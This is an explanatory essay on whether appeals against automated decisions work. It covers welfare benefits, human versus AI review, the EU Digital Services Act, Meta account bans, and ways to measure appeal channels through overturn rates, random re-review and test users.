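While the agency considers her appeal, Ana gets no benefit unless the agency suspends its decision. American courts require a hearing "at a meaningful time", which is not always before payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must hold a hearing before it ends welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

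An agency can approach the question by comparing costs. If *q* is the share of appeals that deserve to succeed, *H* the harm to a wronged person of going without the money, and *L* the agency's loss from paying someone it had rightly refused, then suspending the decision costs less overall when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose an appeal takes two months. The agency pays out 1,200 euros in the meantime and later recovers half of it from people who lose, so *L* is 600. If two months of unpaid rent costs a wronged tenant 3,000 euros in fees, debt and moving, suspending the decision during the appeal is worthwhile whenever more than one appeal in six deserves to succeed. For Michigan's fraud findings, the share would have been well above that.

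Automatic suspension does give people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal, since they collect two more months of benefit. The agency can reduce this problem by deciding faster, because *L* grows with every week of delay. Suspension also gives the agency a reason to decide faster, because it loses money by delaying while payments continue, instead of saving money as it would if they stopped during the appeal.

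Moreira and colleagues include protection during a challenge in their scoring system for contestability, but they score it only as present or absent. The score therefore can't distinguish an agency that keeps paying someone's rent during an appeal from one that only promises not to retaliate.

### When human reviewers correct a machine

Ana's appeal now needs a reviewer, but the review achieves nothing if that person opens the same file, sees 1,800 euros and confirms the refusal.

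Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that most research contradicts the assumption that people can do this reliably. People tend to defer to automated advice (automation bias), and training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. Police in London who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong advice.

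Green, like Huq, finds that people who overrule a machine often do it badly. He cites evidence that American judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He also mentions a more encouraging evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

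Access to more information may explain much of the difference between good and bad corrections. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals from sellers on a large e-commerce platform, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that the first has rejected. It reports that second reviewers often reverse a rejection because they have checked something the first did not, such as a supplier's records, rather than because they reason better about the same documents. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who judge a prediction without any such check. Ana's reviewer should therefore contact the employer or the tax office, which takes time and the authority to ask.

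Seeing the machine's verdict also changes what people find. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes. Reviewers who could not see an AI system's findings marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. When reviewers could see the findings, a majority marked it as wrong in 58% of scenes. Spending longer on the task did not eliminate the difference. The experiment shows that the people who saw the findings were not giving an independent opinion. It does not show which reviews were better, because the AI system may have pointed out real defects that people had missed.

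One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, which Green says can improve decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that build and test software, also recommends this, along with planting faults to test the reviewers. It adds that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it. Hiding the answer is harder in appeals, because reviewers know that the software refused everyone who appeals. The agency could mix in some applications that the software approved, but reviewers would then have more files to read.

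Green also argues that a right to review after the decision leaves the work to the person harmed, and that the harm may be done before the review ends. In Green's view, having a human reviewer also lets officials and suppliers defend a faulty tool and blame junior staff when it fails. Green would require an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

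That would stop some bad systems from starting, which an appeal cannot do. But even a system that deserved approval could confuse two women with the same name, so Ana would still need an appeal. Suspending the decision would partly address Green's complaint about late reviews, though Ana would still have to ask for a review.

### When AI reviews appeals against AI

AI reviewers are quicker and cheaper than people, and Du and colleagues built one for the sellers' appeals. Their system learns from past cases which checks reviewers made, what evidence they used and why the second reviewer disagreed with the first. For a new appeal, it finds similar cases and identifies which checks nobody has done. If an important one is missing, the system asks for more information, such as the original invoice, instead of deciding without it.

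An ordinary language model agreed with human experts on 70.8% of the appeals. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model had to reason from specific checks and could ask for more information, and to 95.8% when it was also given the past cases. In live use it was 96.3%. Du and colleagues also report that no seller wrongly got an account back.

That last result protects the platform more than the sellers. If 20 of 100 rejected sellers deserve reinstatement and a system reinstates 16 of them and nobody else, it agrees with the experts 96% of the time and never approves the wrong person. But it still rejects four sellers who deserve reinstatement. The share of deserving appeals that the system grants would be more useful to Ana.

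The second review also has to be independent of the first. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a second model agreed with all 40 judgements it rechecked. The paper counts this as agreement rather than verification, because the models could share the same errors.

Suppose that software wrongly refuses 1,000 people, all of whom appeal. If a share *s* of the mistakes has a cause that also misleads the reviewer, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of the others, it corrects

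1,000 × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*).

If the reviewer shares half of the system's 1,000 mistakes and misses 10% of the rest, the review corrects 450. Halving the miss rate raises this only to 475, but halving the shared mistakes raises it to 675. In this case, the agency gains much more from making the reviewer more independent than from making the reviewer more accurate.

Review by another company's model would help if the first model had reasoned badly, but not if both models read the same wrong wage record for Ana. Her reviewer needs a separate source, such as the tax office's data matched by her tax number. The reviewer should also decide without seeing the first verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes separating reviewers from the team that builds or runs the models. An AI system that can check the tax office's data would serve Ana better than an employee who can only reread her file.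 If it still refuses her, a person should look at the case, because the dispute may depend on something that neither system can check.

### Deadline, remedy and repair

Moreira and colleagues also ask for defined timelines, since an agency that never answers has in effect refused. A deadline needs a consequence, and the simplest is that payments continue until the agency decides. Requests for more information can undermine the deadline if each one restarts it. The agency could be allowed to pause the deadline only once, to request everything it still needs.

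If Ana wins her appeal, the agency should approve the renewal, pay any months she missed and cover the late fees that its mistake caused. It also has to remove the false wages from her record. Otherwise the software will reject her renewal again next year, and any other office that received the figure may act on it too.

The agency should then look for other people with the same problem. If matching wages by name affected 400 claimants and 5% of them appealed, the agency would see 20 complaints and could easily settle them one by one without noticing the other 380 people. Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring the number and nature of challenges. The nature matters more here, because 20 complaints about being assigned someone else's wages point to a single cause.

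Moreira and colleagues give their highest mark for adaptivity to systems that learn continuously, and a lower one to those that adjust only in response to challenges. But if educated people appeal more often, software that learns directly from appeals may become lenient only towards people like them, and it would also learn from fraudsters who win false appeals. Somebody should find the cause of an error before changing the model. In Ana's case the model needs no retraining, because the agency only has to match wages by tax number instead of by name.

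## Do appeals against social media platforms work?

In the European Union, appeals reverse tens of millions of social media decisions. They help much less when people lose a whole account and cannot persuade the platform to reconsider. Outside the EU, many of those people have nowhere else to appeal.

### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It protects users in the EU wherever the platform is based.

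The first step is the statement of reasons that Article 17 requires a platform to give a user when it removes their post or closes their account. The statement must be clear and specific, and it must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or house rule the user allegedly broke, any part software played, and how to challenge the decision.

Under Article 20 of the DSA, a user who disagrees can then complain to the platform for free, and has at least six months to do so. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform may not fully automate. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the original decision, whereas the DSA lets software ban someone unaided and requires staff only once the person complains. This is a sensible arrangement for companies that remove huge numbers of posts. As under the GDPR, though, the employee may simply approve the software's answer.

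If the platform still refuses, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body of their choice, certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing. The platform must engage with the body in good faith and normally pays the body's fees. The body's rulings are not binding, and the user can still go to court. Since users choose the body and platforms pay for it, a body that wants more cases has some reason to favour users.

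None of these steps suspends the penalty. A shop that sells through Instagram stays closed while its owner appeals.

### What European appeals have produced

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Users didn't need a lawyer or have to pay a fee, so these appeals plainly do some good. The figure does not show how many of the other 115 million or so appeals should have succeeded.

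Few people take their dispute to an outside body. The European Commission says these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether platforms followed their own rules in disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board but is a separate legal entity. Its *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes and accepted about 12,400.

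After reviewing the disputed material, the Centre overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times, an overturn rate of 59%. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the material, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these defaults, users won 88% of the time, but the Centre had examined the material in only 28% of cases.

The results depend heavily on what the user was asking for.

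| Dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left up a post that someone reported | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. More than 4,600 of those involved Meta, which sent the material in fewer than 100 cases.

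When platforms cooperate, the process can work as the law intended. TikTok closed a Romanian user's account for hate speech, then sent the Centre the post that had triggered the ban. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the ruling. A Czech photographer's picture was restored on Facebook about three months after the dispute was submitted, because the photographer had blurred the nudity as Meta's rules required.

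### What a default decision gives the user

Suppose Meta closes a baker's Instagram account and rejects her complaint. She goes to the Appeals Centre, which asks Meta for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta doesn't send it within thirty days, so the Centre rules in her favour.

The baker now has a ruling, but Meta is free to ignore it, and her account will stay closed unless Meta chooses to reopen it. The ruling may support a complaint to a regulator. It does not establish that she followed the rules, because nobody outside Meta has seen what she is accused of doing. The Centre often does not learn whether platforms have carried out its rulings, and it hears every week from users who understandably feel let down by the process. It takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and the baker may have lost most of her customers by then.

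A platform that doesn't answer the Appeals Centre loses by default, but the ruling isn't binding, whereas a claimant in Michigan who didn't answer a questionnaire was found to have committed fraud and billed. The platform may even be better off not answering, because a reasoned ruling against it would show that it had made a mistake.

Platforms do not always withhold material on purpose, and sometimes tell the Centre that they cannot find it. The Centre asks for the last offending post, which does not suit most of these suspensions. Most of the accounts had allegedly broken rules about accounts rather than rules about content, and a ban for running a network of fake profiles may not rest on any single post. It is harder to excuse platforms that sent only the short biography from the user's profile, or that argued Article 21 did not cover repeated sharing of posts that may break the rules,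 an argument the Centre rejects.

If a default reopened the account automatically, and the 35% overturn rate applied to all 5,000 or so defaults, about 1,750 wrongly banned people would get their accounts back, but so would about 3,250 who were rightly banned. The true split could be quite different, because the 35% comes from a small set of cases in which the platform chose to cooperate. A fee that rises with each default would be safer, since it would make ignoring a case expensive without letting scammers back in. The platforms, the outside bodies, regulators and the Commission are working on common standards, which could at least settle what a platform has to send when there is no single offending post.

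### People who reported a post and were refused

Someone who reports a threat and is told it breaks no rules also has the right under the EU's Digital Services Act to complain to the platform and to take the case to an outside body.

People who report posts do better at the Centre than people with suspended accounts, at least on paper, partly because a reported post is usually still online. The Centre may open the user's link and judge the post even if the platform does not send it. It reviewed about two-thirds of these cases, compared with roughly 3% of the account cases.

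The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of the hate speech cases it reviewed (83% of those about TikTok), 37% of harassment cases and 31% of misinformation cases. Campaign groups submitted many of the disputes and probably chose clear examples, so these percentages do not apply to everything users report.

Groups that won disputes over hateful posts rarely got the posts removed. The Centre made more than 1,000 rulings on disputes from three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. It overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, but knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform carried out the ruling. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the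 comments stayed up.

Comments that compare Black footballers to monkeys clearly break Meta's own rules. In less clear cases, a platform may sincerely disagree with a user about whether a post breaks its rules. It also has reason to be careful, because removing a post penalises its author, who may then appeal.

### Wrongful bans in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over more of its moderation and user support. It said people would keep a central role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against closed accounts. Constantin reports that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. Constantin also reports that more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

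Jasmine Ault of Toronto could reach only chatbots after Meta deleted her accounts on 24 September. She lost a Facebook account she had held for 20 years, an Instagram account from 2011 and another for her dog. She told The Canadian Press that she had no way to let her contacts know she hadn't blocked them. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post drawing on CBC reporting, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes, barred her from appealing again and never named the rule she had broken. The EU's DSA does not help her because she lives in Canada. In August, CP24's *This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn’t know why* (2026) described another Toronto user who had lost an account after 16 years and could not reach a person either.

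Users in Europe have had similar trouble despite the DSA. Meta closed the Facebook account of Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, and the linked Instagram accounts of his podcast and his equipment rental business. According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed its link to appeal, he reached a page stating that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support. She reached one employee, who could not help, and Meta permanently disabled the account a few months later.

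Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the DSA requires, but did not answer when asked whether a person always helps review an appeal. People were complaining about vague reasons well before the new AI tools. In April 2025, a complaint published by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, argued that Facebook typically gave users only a generic reference to its rules or the law. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most commonly about account and service restrictions without proper reasons.

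Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers, worked from Portugal and so had rights under the DSA. Notebookcheck reports that Meta never told her which post was the problem, which Article 17 should have prevented. Meta said she could not request another review. That may have been true within Meta, but she could still have gone to an outside body. The DSA requires platforms to tell people about these bodies when rejecting a complaint, but the Appeals Centre reports that platforms have made no progress on explaining this option clearly.

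Publicity seems to matter a great deal. On 17 October, Meta's software disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on the day of its nationwide demonstrations. According to Ballweber's *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (2026), Meta said the account had been unusually active and looked like a bot. Meta restored it after some hours and apologised. Athenia Rodney, who runs an organisation that celebrates Juneteenth in New York, sent Meta her identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn. According to Constantin, nothing worked until the New York Times took up her case.

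None of this shows how common wrongful bans are. Journalists look for people with convincing stories, and a scammer who loses an account will also say he did nothing wrong. The Appeals Centre upheld about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine.

### The platforms' side

Meta's spokesman pointed out that the company's older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. That is a fair defence of the new software, but it does not explain why the appeals failed.

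Scale is a better defence for Meta. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell, an Oversight Board member who criticises much else about the bans, says Meta disables billions of accounts every year, many for entirely legitimate reasons.

A platform that disabled two billion accounts a year and was right about 99.9% of them would still wrongly disable two million. If all those users appealed and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 185 full-time staff, which a company of Meta's size could easily afford. But if spammers used software to contest 1% of the fake accounts, they would add 20 million appeals. The platform would then need about 2,000 staff, and only one appeal in eleven would come from a wronged user.

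A platform therefore has to filter appeals before people read them, and it has good reason not to tell spammers exactly how it caught them. Under the DSA, platforms do not owe a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial spam sent in bulk, and they may stop handling complaints from users who keep submitting obviously unfounded ones. These exceptions would not cover someone like Ault, based on what is publicly known about her case.

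Some bans also protect children. If an account's owner really is sharing child abuse images, leaving the account open during an appeal could do serious harm, and letting the owner download their photographs could give the images back. The platform should keep such an account closed but review the case quickly, because the accusation is among the worst anyone can face. A trained reviewer could often settle it by looking at the flagged file. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board about account bans said Meta had wrongly accused them of this. The Appeals Centre does not accept disputes about child abuse material, so Europeans who face this accusation cannot use it.

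The Centre also excludes hacked accounts, which are a difficult problem for appeals generally. Meta banned Rodney for alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over her accounts. She had to convince Meta that she was the real owner, but a thief with a stolen login would claim the same thing. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. An assistant that can restore accounts is much more useful to both honest users and thieves than one that can only explain the rules.

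Meta is also under pressure to remove more accounts. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that the company does too little against scam advertisements and the fake accounts that post them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Faster and broader removal will probably mean more accounts are removed by mistake, which makes a working appeal more important.

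### The Oversight Board's ruling on account bans

Until 2026 the Oversight Board could review Meta's decisions about posts but not about accounts. Its first ruling on a permanent ban, published on 4 June, was on a case that Meta itself had referred to the Board.

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers because its owner had posted credible threats of severe violence. The owner had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and had abused her in other posts.

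The Board mainly criticised Meta for taking so long to act. Nobody at Meta reviewed the threats promptly, and the journalist got the account closed only because she knew people who worked there. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, since earlier penalties might have led him to change his behaviour.

The Board also found Meta's rules hard to follow. Meta can ban someone at once for an "egregious" violation, or after "strikes" for lesser violations reach a limit. One of its pages says that a 30-day restriction on posting may follow five strikes, and another says ten. On Instagram, the only temporary penalty is a ban on live broadcasting, which Meta had imposed on this user ten times. Many people never broadcast live, so they face no effective penalty between a warning and losing the account. The Board suggested a read-only period during which a user could not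 post.

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case that met its terms, largely from people who did not understand their own bans or thought them wrong. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board responded with principles for all platforms. It said platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain their side in writing, and make sure they can still see the reasons and appeal after losing the account. Platforms should also give priority to human review in borderline cases, and publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules. The Board warned that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process".

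These are sensible principles, but the case was a poor test of appeals. The ban was clearly justified, Meta had chosen the case, and the Board received no statement from the account's owner. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations. The Board still has no authority to accept account cases from users. Meta said it would respond in two months, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

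The Board and McConnell both see some value in Meta's AI support assistant. It works at any hour, can deal with a forgotten password, and can show a user why Meta removed a post and the status of an appeal. Most people who contact support probably need nothing more, but it fails those who need somebody to reverse a ban.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta under the DSA in April 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) included a provisional finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could neither explain why they disagreed nor attach evidence, such as proof that a Facebook page belonged to them. The Irish regulator had forwarded dozens of complaints. Meta denied any breach and said it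 had already changed its appeals, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

The case ended in a settlement. The European Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes the terms. Users who appeal will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files. People who report illegal posts will reach the form in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, and will no longer have to give a legal explanation or read prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first.

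The text box is an improvement because someone whose account was hacked could attach an identity document, a police report and the email announcing a changed password. It is less useful to someone like Soza Martínez, who did not know what he had done wrong and could only guess what to write. The promises about appeals include no deadline for answering them.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero (2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*) that closing the case does not mean Meta complies with the DSA, and it reserved the right to open new proceedings. Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political posts, but no open case concerns Meta's moderation decisions or its handling of complaints.

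Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship and recorded more than 360 reports from EU countries in 2026. She wants the Commission to press Meta to set firm deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. She also wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence that users attach, and how much of that work software will do.

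## How can anyone tell whether an appeal channel works?

The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals that end in reversal, depends on who appeals and how carefully reviewers look, as well as on how often the system gets things wrong. Two systems can have the same overturn rate even if one makes five times as many mistakes as the other, so the rate is an unreliable measure of a system's errors, though many people would treat it as one.

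### Why the overturn rate does not measure error

Let *w* be the share of an operator's decisions that are wrong. Of the people it has wronged, a share *a* appeal, and reviewers reverse the decision for a share *r* of those appellants. Of the people it has treated correctly, a share *b* appeal, and reviewers mistakenly reverse the decision for a share *s* of them. The overturn rate is then

(*w* × *a* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × *b* × *s*) / (*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*).

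The top counts reversals and the bottom counts appeals, both as a share of all decisions.

Suppose a platform acts against 1,000,000 accounts and is wrong about 20,000 (2%) of them. Of the people it wronged, 6,000 appeal, and so do 9,800 of the others. Reviewers reverse the decision in 80% of the appeals where the platform was wrong and 5% of those where it was right. That makes 5,290 reversals in 15,800 appeals, or about 33%.

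Now suppose the platform was wrong about 10% of the accounts, and only 6% of the people it wronged appealed, perhaps because its notices were hard to understand.

| | 2% of decisions wrong | 10% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People wronged | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Wronged people who appeal | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Other people who appeal | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Reversals | 5,290 | 5,290 |
| Overturn rate | 33% | 33% |
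| Wrong decisions left standing | 15,200 | 95,200 |

The platform's own staff could not tell from the appeals which column they were in. Platforms have reversed 30% of appealed decisions in the EU, but no one can tell from that figure either.

An operator can also lower its overturn rate by reviewing appeals badly. If the invented platform's reviewers reversed only 20% of the wrongful decisions they saw, the rate would fall to 11% and the software would look more accurate. In their study of an e-commerce platform, Du and colleagues looked closely at 27 of the sellers' appeals. The 19 that ended in reversal took nearly five investigative steps on average, more than the others. Reviewers may have looked longer at cases that already seemed promising, but an operator that cut checking time would probably reverse fewer decisions.

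Dividing reversals by all decisions is even more misleading. The invented platform could report reversing only 0.5% of its actions when the true error rate was 2% or 10%.

### What appeals can still disprove

Appeals data can sometimes show that an operator's claim of accuracy is false, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains, but it can't show that a system is accurate. If a platform claims that 99% of its 1,000,000 removals were correct, it is claiming at most about 10,000 wrongful ones. If it has reversed 12,000 of those removals for good reason, the claim is false, whatever share of users appealed. When few people appeal, or the reversals are counted too early, the test misses more false claims, but it still won't show a true claim to be false.

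Mistaken reversals can make this test unreliable, though. Suppose the invented platform claims to be right 99.5% of the time, which allows 5,000 errors. It made 5,290 reversals, more than that limit, but 490 were mistakes, and the 4,800 genuine ones are consistent with the claim. They would disprove a claim of 99.6%, which allows only 4,000 errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* therefore advises platforms to have people judge a sample of granted appeals again without knowing the outcomes.

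The test can expose exaggerated claims but is not useful for much else. Even if 100,000 of the invented platform's decisions were wrong, its appeals could not disprove a claim of 99% accuracy.

### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

A better test is to have careful reviewers recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. The invented platform has 984,200 of these. If 2% of all its decisions were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 28 mistakes, compared with about 191 if 10% were wrong. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the sample would take one person about two months, which is very little work for a company that acts against a million accounts.

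The second look has to be better than an ordinary appeal review. Suppose the people checking the sample are as error-prone as the platform's usual reviewers, who miss 20% of wrongful decisions and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones. In the first case they would mark about 121 decisions as wrong, and only 23 of those would be real mistakes. If they mark a share *m* of the sample as wrong, the operator can correct for this by estimating the true share as

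(*m* − *s*) / (*r* − *s*).

This gives the right answer here, 1.4%. But if the operator believed *s* was 4% when it was really 5%, it would get 2.7%, nearly twice the correct figure. Having two people examine each case and settle their disagreements is usually easier than measuring a careless reviewer's error rate that precisely.

After a lawsuit, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined the fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. It was the most informative check of this kind, though it covered every case instead of a sample. Operators don't seem to publish such checks voluntarily.

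Outsiders have had trouble checking platforms' decisions. The EU's public database of moderation decisions contains the platforms' reasons but not the posts themselves, so nobody can use it to re-judge the posts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a regulator have been able to ask the largest platforms for internal data to study risks to society. A random sample of closed accounts whose owners never appealed would be worth requesting.

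An operator should also sample rare and serious decisions separately. If 1% of its actions are permanent bans, a random sample of 2,000 actions will include only about 20 bans, which may be too few to reveal even a large problem.

### Planted errors and test users

An operator can test its reviewers by sending them cases whose answers it already knows. It might create 100 accounts that its rules permit, ban them, and appeal. If reviewers restore 80, the operator's estimate of *r* is 80%, give or take about eight points. The operator also needs to include accounts that deserve their bans, because a reviewer who restored everything would score perfectly on the first set.

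Airports already test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. There is no well-known published test like this for appeals, although one would be easier to run than the airport test. Armies could also adapt the method to see whether a drone's crew recognises a surrender.

The weakness of planted cases is that somebody has to think of them. An agency that had never considered that two women might share a name would not have planted a case like that of Ana, the invented claimant whose file contained another woman's wages. Random re-review can find mistakes nobody expected, provided the reviewers can check a source other than the faulty file.

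Test users go through the whole channel from the outside to check whether the notice arrives, the link works, the form accepts their document and anyone answers. One test call would have revealed that Cash App's customer service number led to a recorded message. A test user could also have found the page stating that Meta was reviewing documents the journalist Fran Soza Martínez had never sent.

The European Commission's checks on how platforms handled hate speech are the best-known example on social media. In 2022, organisations across the EU reported more than 3,600 posts they considered illegal, some through the same forms as ordinary users, and platforms removed about 64% of them. The checks tested the channel for reporting posts, not the one for appealing against bans, and they relied on the organisations' own view of what was illegal.

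Testing appeals is harder for outsiders, because a tester first needs the platform to make a mistake. Platforms also forbid fake accounts, so banning a tester for using one isn't a mistake. To allow such tests, regulators could require platforms to let approved testers use accounts that moderators can't recognise as test accounts.

### Where people drop out and how long the rest wait

In the first version of the invented platform, 14,000 of the 20,000 wronged people never appealed and another 1,200 appealed and lost. Perfect reviewers would have corrected only those 1,200 additional cases. If half of the people who never appealed had done so, the existing reviewers would have corrected another 5,600. So the operator needs to know where in the process people give up.

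*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* takes from earlier work a set of steps that run from notice of the decision to the review. An operator can use these steps as a list of what to count, and should also count how many people got their account or money back.

Atreja and colleagues published numbers for several of these steps in their experiment with Reddit bans, where most people gave up at the bot's form. Whether this was a problem depends on who gave up. Calculating from the study's statistics, someone whose first message gave them an even chance of success had about a 66% chance of finishing the form, so roughly one in three such people dropped out, which is a little worrying. However, the study estimated the chance of success from the moderators' past decisions, and moderators may reinstate a guilty person who apologises well.

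People who never appeal are harder to study because they leave no record in the appeals system. An operator can ask a random sample of the people it has penalised whether they knew they could appeal and, if they didn't appeal, why not. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines the barriers that activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users faced when they tried to recover posts or accounts through automated appeals. Studies like this can suggest what to ask, but they can't show how many people had each problem.

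Delay matters too. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the median time they take to decide complaints. For disputes that go to outside bodies, they must also publish the share of rulings they carried out. These figures are useful, but a median can hide the longest delays. Suppose a platform decides 900 appeals in two days each and leaves 100 undecided after six months. Its median is two days. The share of people still waiting after 30 days would be more informative. The wait should be measured from the start of the penalty until the person has the account back, since a favourable decision doesn't help them if nobody carries it out.

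### Results by language and disability

A channel can also work well on average but badly for one group. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* notes this limitation of its own test, which checks reviewers' overall error rate but does not limit their error rate in any particular category.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook deleted during the Palestine-Israel conflict, comes close to an outside re-review for one language. Arabic-speaking volunteers judged the deleted posts by Facebook's rules and by their own opinion, and their reading of the rules often differed from the company's. These differences suggest that a platform may miss some errors if only its own staff measure them. They don't settle who was right, since Facebook wrote the rules and the volunteers may have sympathised with the posts.

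*Who Should Set the Standards?* also cites research showing that transgender users, African-American users and political conservatives report more moderation than others do. More frequent removals could mean that moderators are harsher to a group or that the group breaks more rules. Re-reviewing a random sample of decisions for each group would help to tell which, as long as the reviewers did not share the original moderators' bias.

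The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. They don't have to report it for Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak but which is not an official language. The requirement also covers the software's original decisions, not appeals, so a platform can comply without revealing whether an appeal in Maltese succeeds as often as the same appeal in German.

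Test users can check whether an appeal channel works by submitting matched cases. American investigators have long tested landlords by sending pairs of home-seekers who have similar incomes but differ in race. An appeals tester could submit the same facts and evidence in two languages, or in one fluent appeal and one clumsy one.

There is very little published evidence on how well appeal channels work for disabled people. Operators generally don't know which of their users are disabled, and asking everyone would mean collecting sensitive data. They can instead pay blind people to complete an appeal with a screen reader, or ask deaf people to try a channel that depends on a phone call. A few testers would be enough to find a button that a screen reader can't detect, but measuring whether reviewers treat disabled people differently would take many more.

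### What independent audits add

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors check whether a platform meets the Act's duties on complaints and most of its other requirements. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and a platform that receives recommendations has a month to explain what it will do about them.

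Unlike outsiders, auditors can interview staff, read logs and draw their own sample of complaints, so they could run most of the tests described above. But they mainly check whether the platform has complied with the law. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints promptly, diligently and without discrimination, and to reverse a decision when a complaint gives them sufficient grounds. A platform could do all of this and still do nothing for 14,000 wronged people who never complained. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, although the Act bars firms that have recently done certain other work for them.

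Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* is a checklist that outsiders can apply without inside access. Its criteria include whether a company discloses how long reviews take, what part automation plays, and whether at least one person who had no part in the original decision reviews each appeal. The checklist is good for exposing a company that makes no promises. A company that published the right promises and broke them could still do well on it, so test users are also needed to check whether companies keep their promises.

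### What experiments on users have found

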